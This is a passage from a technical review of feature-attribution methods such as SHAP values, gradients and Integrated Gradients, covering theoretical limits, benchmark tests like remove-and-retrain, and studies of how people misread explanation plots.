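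The theorem also concerns a reader who sees the attribution for only one input. Someone who plots the SHAP values of many applicants against their incomes can learn much more, at least when the model has few interactions. Both lenders with a SHAP value of 0 in the table gave the applicant an average score, so in both cases 0 is a correct answer to the question of why the score differs from the average.

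### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation tells us anything substantial about a model, regardless of what we want to know. They start with a class of models we consider possible. Learning the prediction f(x) rules out every model with a different output at x. Learning the explanation then rules out every remaining model that would have a different explanation at x. They call the explanation informative if this second step makes the class less complex.

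To measure complexity, they use *Rademacher complexity*, which describes how well a class can fit random noise. We draw n inputs from the data and toss a coin to give each one a label σi of +1 or −1. We then find the function in the class that matches the labels best, and average over many draws:

Rn(F) = E[sup (σ1·f(x1) + ... + σn·f(xn))/n],

where sup is the highest value that any function f in the class F can reach.

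Suppose we know that B, whose income is 4, scores 6, and that the score is a straight line in income with a slope between −1 and 1. With n = 1, suppose we draw an income of 8. The best line then has a slope of 1 for the label +1 and −1 for the label −1. In both cases, the slope adds 4 to the product of the label and the score, because 8 is 4 units from B's income. The amounts added for incomes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 2, 0, 2 and 4, so the complexity is their average, 2. If we then learn the slope, only one line is left and it can't change with the labels, so the complexity falls to 0 and the gradient is informative.

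Now suppose the score may also depart from the line by up to a thousandth of a point. The slope at B might then come from a tiny, steep ripple. Every line we considered before is still possible, because we can add a ripple to it that gives the right slope at B's income. The complexity stays at about 2, and the gradient is no longer informative, although it does rule out some functions.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, and for polynomials of unlimited degree. Limiting the size of the slopes doesn't help by itself, because they can still change abruptly. Gradients become informative if we also limit how fast the slopes change.

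### SHAP values and deep trees

Günther and colleagues show that, with independent draws, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though they depend on the model's behaviour over a larger part of the input space than gradients do. Every coalition except the empty one keeps at least one of the values in x, so the SHAP values at x depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one value with x. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn input almost never shares an exact value with x. A deep tree can put each drawn input in its own tiny box and give it any label, while the rest of the tree produces the required SHAP values.

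This argument doesn't apply to the loan data, where half of all applicants have the same job value as A. It does apply to generalized additive models whose curves are deep trees, even though a plot of SHAP values describes such models well. One applicant's SHAP values give one point on each curve, relative to the curve's average height. A deep tree's curve can take any value elsewhere. To read a curve from a plot, we need many points and some reason to think the curve doesn't jump between them.

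SHAP values are informative for trees of limited depth, and for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, if n is large enough. In both proofs, the information comes from completeness. For example, B's SHAP values add up to 1.5 and B's score is 6, so the average score must be 4.5. This is informative in the sense that it rules out many models, but it doesn't tell B how to get a better score.

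Even the grid result can fail when features are redundant. If two features are always equal, like the two income records, and we already know the average output, the SHAP values may add no information, because we can make a model match them by changing its outputs for pairs of records that never occur.

### Richer explanations

We can also add information to the explanation instead of restricting the models. Günther and colleagues show that, even if we know only that slopes are limited, a gradient becomes informative when it comes with a bound on how much it changes within a stated distance. Telling B that each extra dollar raises the score at the same rate for the next $10,000 is much more useful than giving B the slope alone. An *anchor* is a rule such as "the lender approves nearly everyone with an income above $50,000". A rule that covers part of the population and has no exceptions is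 informative however complex the model is, but a rule with exceptions is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth.

One could object that an explanation only has to describe a decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation algorithms examine the model at other inputs too, and that we can hardly judge an explanation in isolation. The objection still has some force, because A's SHAP value of 0.75 for the job exactly describes the model's average outputs, whether or not it makes the class of possible models less complex.

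The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer. Günther and colleagues say they don't yet know how smooth a model must be for its gradients to be useful in practice. The restriction need not exclude good models, since some accurate image classifiers they cite have low curvature. They argue that explanations of this kind are unsuitable for audits and regulation unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable.

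### Sufficient sets and relevant features

Logic-based explanations also rely on rules without exceptions. A set of features is *sufficient* for a prediction if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is *minimal* if removing any feature would make it insufficient. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise. They argue that an adequate measure of importance should be zero for every irrelevant feature and nonzero for every relevant one.

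*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example of a two-feature model whose SHAP values fail both requirements. The four inputs are equally likely, and α is any nonzero number.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), fixing x1 guarantees an output of 1. Fixing x2 doesn't, because the output could still be 1 + 2α. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x1}, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. The expected output is 1 − α if we know neither feature, 1 if we know x1, 1 + α if we know x2, and 1 if we know both.

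| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | α | 0 |
| x2, then x1 | −α | 2α |
| SHAP value | 0 | α |

The relevant feature gets zero because its two contributions cancel. The irrelevant feature gets α, which we can make as large as we like.

Both faults also occur in classifiers whose features and outputs are all 0 or 1. Huang and Marques-Silva give a model that outputs x2 when x1 is 1, and x3 when x1 is 0. At (1, 0, 1) the model outputs x2, so x3 is irrelevant, but its SHAP value is 1/8. At (1, 1, 1) all three features are relevant, but the SHAP value of x1 is 0. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a classifier with four features that has both faults at the same input. The features' SHAP values there are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0, although the third feature is irrelevant and the fourth is relevant.

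Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that such classifiers exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three, depending on the fault. Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to models with limited slopes and to models that are differentiable any number of times, so smoothness does not prevent the problem. Better estimation does not prevent it either, because all the SHAP values in these examples are exact.

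The loan model has one of the same faults as these contrived-looking counterexamples. Suppose the lender approves every score of at least 5, and the output is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Applicant A's income guarantees approval by itself, so A's job is irrelevant. The approval rate is 9/16 among all applicants and 5/8 among those with a job. Learning about A's job before A's income therefore raises the expected output, and the job gets a SHAP value of 1/24. If A were about to lose the job, this positive value could wrongly suggest that the approval was at risk.

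### Repairing the value function

Huang and Marques-Silva at first doubted that a different value function would solve the problem. For one class of logical circuits, there are fast algorithms for exact SHAP values, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm for it is known. If a new value function gave SHAP values that were zero exactly for the irrelevant features, computing those values would be at least as hard as deciding relevance. They suggested instead listing all the minimal sufficient sets and ranking features by how often they appear in them, giving smaller sets more weight. But the number of sets can grow exponentially.

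Later work attributes the problem to the value function, not to Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the formula and changes the value function to obtain a form of the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures voting power. A coalition of voters either wins or loses, and we can similarly set v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

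The resulting values meet both requirements, and the proof is short.

1. If i is irrelevant and S ∪ {i} is sufficient, then S ∪ {i} contains a minimal sufficient set. That set doesn't include i, so S was already sufficient. Adding i therefore never changes v, and i gets zero.
2. If i is relevant, it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. Without i, that set is not sufficient, so adding i raises v from 0 to 1. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no negative contribution can cancel this one, and i gets a positive value.

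In the two-feature example, x1 now gets 1 and x2 gets 0. In the loan decision, A's income gets 1 and A's job gets 0. But the new value function doesn't depend on how much the output changes. If the prediction to explain is A's exact score of 7, income, job and savings are all necessary, and each gets 1/3, although income contributes five of the seven points.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) cites two other groups, which replace Shapley values with different measures. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which measures how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer, suggests that its Shapley-based measures could be adapted to measure feature importance. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews the work on new value functions and on algorithms for computing the corrected values.

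### Relevance as one sense of importance

The counterexamples refute SHAP values as a measure of importance only if importance means logical relevance. In the two-feature model, x2 is not a null player, because it changes the expected output when x1 is unknown. Under Shapley's axioms, α is its correct share of the difference from the average output. Huang and Marques-Silva can reply that researchers have not presented the method this way. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets zero. Many readers would take this to be about the individual prediction being explained, and would also expect a feature with a value of zero to have no influence, but the counterexamples show that this reading is wrong.

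Logical relevance is limited too, because it doesn't measure the size of a feature's effect. In a linear model with continuous features, every feature with a nonzero coefficient is relevant to the exact output, however small the coefficient. To avoid this, Létoffé and colleagues let the analyst treat outputs within a tolerance δ as the same, so whether a feature is relevant depends on δ. For example, A's job is relevant to the score of 7 when δ is zero, but irrelevant when δ is two points, because A's income alone keeps the score at 5 or above.

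A sufficient set must also guarantee the prediction for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. If the lender adds the fraud rule for mismatched income records, A's income, job and savings no longer guarantee a score of 7, because the second income record could in principle be lower than the first. The second record therefore becomes relevant, even though the rule has never changed anyone's score.

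## Experiments that compare the scores with known answers

The theorems in the previous section concern the worst model in a class. To test the scores on particular models, researchers have run experiments where they already know which features matter. They first have to define "matter", and scores that measure importance in the same sense have an advantage.

### A chaotic system with known equations

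Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection that weather researchers have long used to study chaos. Three numbers describe its state, and they change over time according to

dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z.

The state traces out a shape with two lobes, like a butterfly's wings. A small change in the starting state hardly alters the forecast on a lobe, but near the centre it can determine which lobe the state moves to next.

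Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead. On held-out data it had an R² of 0.9999, which means that it accounted for 99.99% of the variance. They then used the equations to calculate how the true future state responds to small changes in the present one. These true slopes don't depend on the network. By putting them into the formulas for different scores, Higgs and colleagues obtained three reference answers:

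- The slopes themselves are the reference for the network's gradient.
- The slopes multiplied by the present state are the reference for Gradient×Input. They are also the reference for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the prediction back through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed.
- The slopes averaged along a path from a baseline, then multiplied by the change from the baseline, are the reference for Integrated Gradients and for Shapley values.

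The first reference counts an input as important if a small change in it would change the forecast, while the other two count it as important if it accounts for part of the forecast. The last of the three equations shows how much the answers can differ. At the state (2, 3, 15), z changes at a rate of 2·3 − (8/3)·15 = −34.

| Calculation for dz/dt | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3 | 2 | −2.67 |
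| Slope times value | 6 | 6 | −40 |
| Integrated from a baseline of zero | 3 | 3 | −40 |

x matters most when judged by slope, but z matters most by a wide margin in either of the other calculations. Only the last row adds up to −34.

Seven explanation methods, applied to the network at 500 states, fell into three groups that matched the three references. The absolute sizes of a method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for its own group, but at 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for another group. The exception was a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with those of Gradient×Input, compared with 0.95 for two other versions of LRP.

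Backpropagation computes the network's gradient exactly, so any difference between the gradient and the true slopes comes from what the network learned. The high correlations are therefore not independent evidence that the methods work. The low correlations are more informative for users, because they show that this network's gradient agreed poorly with a correct attribution even though the gradient was exact and the network had learned roughly the right slopes.

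The signs of the scores agreed with the matching reference 90% to 100% of the time, and with the other references 65% to 76% of the time. Higgs and colleagues attribute the 65% to 76% agreement to the equations fixing the sign of each slope. That can't be the whole explanation, because the slope of dz/dt with respect to x is y, which is positive on one lobe and negative on the other. Multiplying a slope by a negative value also reverses its sign.

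### Good forecasts with the wrong slopes

Higgs and colleagues also found that agreement with the references can be poorest where the network forecasts best. On the lobes, errors in the starting state don't grow quickly, so a network can forecast well even if its slopes are wrong. Near the centre, it needs roughly the right slopes to forecast at all, but chaos still makes its forecasts less accurate.

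The evidence for this is indirect. For each state, they calculated how much more the system stretches small changes in one direction than in another. For six of the seven methods, disagreement with the matching reference fell as this ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The network's forecast error rose only weakly with the ratio, with a correlation of 0.23. The measure of disagreement may also contribute to the pattern, because it is relative to the overall size of the slopes. The slopes are larger near the centre, so an error of a given size produces a lower disagreement score there.

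Larger weather models can have the same problem. Higgs and colleagues describe a study in which Tian and colleagues compared the gradients of GraphCast with the sensitivities of a conventional weather model. GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact, but they overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten and did not show the expected influence of upwind conditions. They could therefore help a forecaster understand GraphCast, but not the atmosphere. Even the conventional model is only an approximate reference, because nobody knows the exact equations for real weather.

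### Ten simulated mechanisms

Researchers who simulate their data know the whole mechanism, but a score can still look right or wrong depending on which definition of importance they judge it by. *Null importance* demonstrates this with ten simulated mechanisms. Each has 18 features, 12 that are pure noise and six that have a planned role. For each method, the paper calculates the fraction of the total score that goes to features that don't matter, so a perfect method gets zero. It then repeats the calculation on the same scores with other definitions of "doesn't matter".

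Seven of the ten mechanisms include features that matter in some senses and not in others. The table describes four of these seven.

| Feature | Senses in which it doesn't matter | Senses in which it matters | Methods that give it credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stand-in, highly correlated with a feature in the formula | Conditional, risk-based, functional, causal | Marginal | Correlation |
| An early link in a causal chain | Conditional, risk-based, functional | Marginal, causal | Correlation, SAGE |
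| A near copy, where the formula uses the average of the original and the copy | Conditional, risk-based, causal | Marginal, functional | Integrated Gradients, permutation importance |
| A noisy square of a feature, where the analyst considers only linear models | Conditional, functional, causal | Marginal, risk-based | Lasso |

If early links in the causal chains are treated as unimportant, SAGE did worse than every other method on those chains because it includes coalitions that lack the later links, as the Shapley scores did in the earlier chain example. Integrated Gradients correctly shows that the formula uses the near copy, but someone deciding what to measure could drop the copy with almost no loss.

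The answer key for the near copy is doubtful. The copy contains a little noise of its own, and the formula uses that noise, so the copy adds some information about the outcome. Setting the copy to a new value would also change the outcome, so it should count as a cause. The "causal" entry in that row therefore looks like a mistake, and the other two entries are only approximately correct.

Some failures were unrelated to the choice of sense. Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) should have been able to detect the interactions in the two mechanisms that depend entirely on them, but it didn't because the fitted models hadn't learned them. In the mechanism with stand-ins, MinShap gave zero to every feature, including the ones the formula uses. Each of these adds only a little when its stand-in is present, and MinShap takes the smallest of many noisy estimates, which lowered the result to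 zero. These simulations test SAGE and Integrated Gradients, but not SHAP values for single predictions or plain gradients.

The paper applies Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients to its ten images of the digit zero. The plain gradient maps are nearly blank for the confident predictions, which is correct if a pixel matters only when a small change in it would change the predicted probability. The Gradient×Input maps are also blank, because the method multiplies the same tiny gradients by the pixel values. The Integrated Gradients maps are not, because that method also uses gradients from partway along the path from the baseline to the image, where the network is less certain.

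The SHAP maps were diffuse, but this may be due to estimation error rather than the SHAP values themselves. The values were estimated from 7,300 coalitions of the 784 pixels, and according to the paper, more coalitions could make the patterns clearer.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Nobody knows which pixels a network relies on in ordinary photographs, so researchers looked for a test that doesn't need this information. The obvious one is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure how much the network's accuracy drops. But if the network wasn't trained on photographs with missing pixels, its accuracy may drop because these photographs are unfamiliar, regardless of which pixels were deleted.

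Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a new network on the damaged photographs. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image using the original network.
2. In each image, replace a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
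3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the scores.

The right answer is therefore the set of pixels whose removal makes a new network perform worst. This is close to the risk-based sense of importance, but the test removes many features at once, and it removes different ones from each image.

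A test with random deletion showed how much retraining matters. The original network was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Deleting 90% of the pixels at random reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network was unfamiliar with such images, not because the images had lost information.

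Hooker and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods on three collections of photographs. Gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, although it takes more computation. Two related methods did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later reported similar results for Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP. When either method chose which pixels to remove from a set of small photographs, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

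### What a removal test can miss

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but it means measuring the accuracy of a different model. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way to choose baselines for image classifiers, objects that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than those of one particular network.

In the loan example, gradients and SHAP values computed with independent draws correctly show that the formula ignores the second income record. This correct description would look worthless by ROAR's standard, because a new model trained without the first record can use the second and be just as accurate.

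Without retraining, we would test the formula we want to explain, but on applicants unlike the real ones. For example, if the formula includes the fraud rule for mismatched income records, replacing everyone's first record with the average, 5, would trigger the rule for every applicant whose second record is 2 or 4.

Hooker and colleagues discuss both limits. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information. They recommend deleting different percentages of the pixels, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

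Even a large drop in accuracy can have another cause. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from photographs of birds, scattering the deletions or removing a single rectangle.

| Share of pixels deleted | Accuracy after scattered deletion | Accuracy after deleting one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
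| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither way uses any information about the network, but the rectangle scores much better on ROAR. This is because a new network can use neighbouring pixels to fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole.

This suggests that simply blurring a method's maps, so that the highest scores form patches, can improve its result. Song and colleagues tested blurring on nine kinds of map, with three sets of images and three levels of deletion, which gave 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of them. It also improved 78 of 81 results on ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently. Some of the differences were small, and the comparisons were not independent, but the direction was very consistent.

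Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, because the blurred map depends on nothing but the original map. This is an instance of the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If A is the original map, Ã the processed map, Z the facts about the network and the explanation method, and X the image, then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X),

where I(Z; A | X) is the amount of information that A gives about Z once we know X.

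Song and colleagues also give an example in which processing destroys all of this information and the ROAR result still improves. Two features are independent coin tosses, and the label equals the first. The map ranks the first feature highest in half of all cases and the second in the other half. ROAR deletes the higher-ranked feature, and the best new model is then 75% accurate. If we replace every map with one that ranks the first feature highest, accuracy falls to 50%, the level of guessing. The lower accuracy is a better ROAR result, but the maps are now all the same and contain no information about the model.

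*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had found a similar effect on a small scale. A method called InputIBA did slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps removed the difference. Blur may also have helped the two successful methods in the original benchmark, but it can't fully explain their success, because ordinary SmoothGrad also averages many maps and did badly.

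Some researchers run the reverse test, keeping the features with the highest scores. Higgs and colleagues describe an air-pollution network by Kim and colleagues in which a small subset of the inputs accounted for about 80% of the LRP scores. A new network trained on that subset alone forecast about as well as the original. The subset was therefore sufficient for forecasting, but when inputs are correlated, a different subset might have done just as well.

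### Planted signals

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test whether pixels with large slopes are more useful for classification than pixels with small ones. They trained one new network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest slopes, and another on images that kept an equal number of pixels with the smallest slopes. If large slopes mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

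For a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers, the pixels with large slopes were more useful. For a similar network trained on pictures of clothing, they were no more useful than pixels chosen at random. For two deeper networks trained on photographs of objects, the pixels with *small* slopes were more useful whenever the new networks were given less than 40% of the image.

In networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors, the pixels with large slopes were instead the more useful ones on all four sets of images. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with slopes of the training loss and got similar results, so the findings don't depend on the arbitrary part of raw-score slopes that Srinivas and Fleuret identified.

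All of this evidence relied on retrained networks. To get a firmer answer, Shah and colleagues made images in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or the bottom block.

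Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of these images correctly. Erasing the pattern of lines changed almost none of their predictions, which is direct evidence that these networks didn't need it. Yet their gradient maps highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while the maps of networks trained to resist attacks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the slopes in one block reflect the digits that appear there in other images, which they call *feature leakage*. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on images in which the digit is always at the top. The gradient maps for these networks highlighted only the top block.

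A model with two input positions shows how leakage can arise. Suppose one position contains a signal of +1 or −1 and the other contains 0. The model f(x) = x1 + x2 outputs the signal whichever position it is in. Its gradient is (1, 1) for every input, so the gradient doesn't show which position contains the signal.

This model is linear, so its gradient can't vary from one input to another. Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can also occur in networks that are flexible enough to avoid it. They consider a network with one very wide hidden layer and inputs made up of d blocks. The signal appears in one of the first d/2 blocks, and every block contains a little noise. They show that at least one of the classifiers with the widest possible margin between the two classes has gradients of equal size in all of the first d/2 blocks, and zero in the rest, for every input. In a simulation with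 ten blocks, an ordinary network did the same, but the gradients of a network trained to resist adversarial attacks highlighted only the block with the signal.

The result shows that slopes can be correct and still fail to locate the evidence in an image. In the two-position model, a small signal in the empty position would change the output. Gradient×Input would give the input (1, 0) the scores (1, 0), which locate the signal because the empty position has a value of zero. The pattern of lines in the images has nonzero pixel values, so multiplying by them wouldn't necessarily remove the pattern from the map.

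*Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* (Yasin, Hare and Marcu, 2024) also reports experiments in which gradients don't necessarily find the features that should get credit for a prediction. The paper concludes that sensitivity and importance are different, as applicant A's saturated income also illustrates.

### Randomising the network

Another kind of test checks only whether an explanation of a network changes when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a map looks the same in both cases, a user can't infer much from it about what the network learned.

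Shah and colleagues report that plain gradients passed these checks, but Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network) failed. Gradients did no better than chance in ROAR, which is compatible with passing these checks because a map can depend on the network without marking the pixels that a new network would need.

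Integrated Gradients probably fails because it multiplies the slopes by the input. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero whatever the network does, so a white digit on a black background keeps its outline even if the slopes are random. Completeness does force the shares to add up to a different total when the network's outputs change, but a person comparing two maps by eye will notice the outline first.

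Two maps can also look alike because both are correct. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, two networks that perform different tasks may both depend on the object's pixels. The test is therefore most useful when the two networks clearly ought to rely on different parts of the image. Passing it doesn't show that a map is accurate.

### A feature that cancels noise

Many tests with planted signals count a method as wrong if it gives credit to a feature unrelated to the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have drawn attention to an exception, the *suppressor variable*. It is statistically unrelated to the outcome but deserves credit because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

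Suppose one microphone records speech plus a hum, and a second microphone records only the hum. Let speech and hum be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The features are x1 = speech + hum and x2 = hum, and we want to recover the speech. The best model is

f(x) = x1 − x2,

which recovers it perfectly. The second microphone contains no speech, and its correlation with the outcome is zero. But without it, the best we can do is to predict x1/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5.

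When the speech is 1 and the hum is 2, then x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the output is 1.

| Score | First microphone | Second microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the speech | 0.71 | 0 |
| Slope | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP value, independent draws | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP value, conditional draws | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Rise in squared error when set to its average, same model | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in squared error when left out, new model | 1 | 0.5 |

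Every score except the correlation is nonzero for the second microphone. The SHAP value with conditional draws averages the microphone's contribution over the two orders in which we can learn the inputs. If we learn x2 first, our expectation of the speech stays at 0, so x2 contributes 0. If we learn x1 = 3 first, we expect half of it to be speech, or 1.5. Learning x2 then lowers that expectation to 1, a contribution of −0.5. The average of the two contributions is −0.25.

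The credit correctly reflects what the model uses and which microphones we need, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the second microphone picks up speech. A neuroscientist could make the same mistake by inferring that a brain area is involved in a task because the sensor above it gets a large weight in a model of brain recordings. In the terms of *Null importance*, the second microphone is marginally null but not conditionally null. A test that treats marginal importance as the correct answer would therefore penalise an accurate description of the model.

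Suppressors don't explain Shah and colleagues' result, because the networks made almost the same predictions after the pattern of lines was removed. Removing a suppressor, such as the second microphone's recording, would have changed the output.

They may, however, explain part of a result that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining. Their artificial dataset has 16 features, generated as

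x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and the label depends on whether z is positive. The list of coefficients a is zero except for the first four features, so only these contain the signal z. The noise η is shared by all 16 features in different amounts, given by d, and ε is separate noise for each feature. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares. They treated the four features with the signal as the important ones and a ranking that puts the other 12 first as the worst possible.

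When they removed features in this worst order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it didn't fall until they had removed the 12 and started on the other four. They took this as evidence that the test without retraining gives a useless ranking a good score.

But the 12 features are suppressors. They contain the shared noise η, which is large compared with the signal, and a least-squares model generally gives them weight to subtract it. Removing some of them from the trained model's input leaves part of η in its output, so we should expect accuracy to fall if the model was using them. A retrained model can do without them because the first four features contain η in different amounts, so a weighted combination of those four can cancel it. The ranking was therefore a poor guide to where the signal was, but the 12 features did matter to the model that Hooker and colleagues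 had trained.

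## How people read the scores, and what would justify the reading

A correct score can still mislead someone who thinks it measures something else. How likely this is depends on who reads the scores and what they use them for.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were its most common form. Most readers were engineers debugging their own models, and few organisations showed explanations to the people their models affected. Organisations often judged an explanation by whether it matched the intuition of domain experts, and some teams in finance and insurance checked completeness. Neither test would reveal a misreading, because completeness holds for every baseline, and an expert who expects income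 to matter will probably accept a chart with income at the top, whatever the chart measures. The interviews took place before 2020, and most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI. The findings therefore describe early use by interested organisations.

### Data scientists and SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Five used plots from the standard SHAP software, and the other six used a generalized additive model (GAM) with plots of its curves. The study's aim was to see whether the plots helped people notice six common problems, some of which the researchers had planted in the data. For example, they had changed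 the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly, so the model's predictions jumped at age 38.

Four of the eleven noticed this problem. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, but they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data and wrote, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The SHAP plot correctly showed that the model gave 38-year-olds a higher prediction. The test result matched the plot because both relied on the same altered data, so the match was not evidence that the data were sound.

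Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, 97 of whom saw SHAP plots. About half of all participants saw manipulated plots, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model as equally ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds considered it ready. One person who had seen manipulated SHAP plots wrote that the charts helped to "infer reasonable things about the model".

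People who saw GAM plots read them more accurately than people who saw SHAP plots, and found the task less demanding. The two groups also had different models, so the plots may not be the only reason. Too much trust was a problem with both tools, which suggests that a better formula for the scores would not remove it. More experienced data scientists were somewhat less inclined to recommend the model based on nonsensical plots.

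### Coloured words

Explanations of text models often shade each word according to its score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the shading as intended. They showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from reviews and asked them to imagine a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. A deeper red was supposed to mean that a word was more important to the model, but the researchers had chosen the shades at random. The participants rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the model, which gave 7,500 ratings.

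The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people did largely follow the explanation. But other properties also had an effect at the same shade:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the rise is due to the larger coloured area.
- Words with a strong positive or negative meaning got higher ratings. This suggests that people partly answered what would matter to them if they were judging the review.
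- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences.

One participant gave a red full stop a rating of only 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would be important. There is no correct rating for a given shade, so we can't say how accurate each person was. Still, the scores were chosen at random, so word length carried no information about them and should not have affected the ratings.

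Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores. Word length had a significant effect in all three studies, while most other effects appeared in only one or two. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of the effects, including word length, on Wikipedia texts with both random scores and SHAP values. These distortions come from the display and the reader, so agreeing on the right formula would not remove them.

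### Confidence without accuracy

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested their eight versions of SHAP on people. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, did 3,735 reviews of cases such as card payments and loan applications. They saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values with short sentences generated from those values. They decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence.

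No version reliably improved their accuracy. Depending on the version, the odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds with no explanation. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the highest estimate, 1.19, runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study can't rule out a moderate gain or a small loss.

Explanations that used conditional draws, counterfactual references or a baseline of average values each raised the odds of greater confidence by about 50% to 60%. With ordinary independent draws, the increase was only 11%, which could easily be due to chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Their results are consistent with it but don't establish it, because accuracy did not clearly fall. Establishing it would require evidence that people followed the model's wrong predictions more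 often when they saw an explanation.

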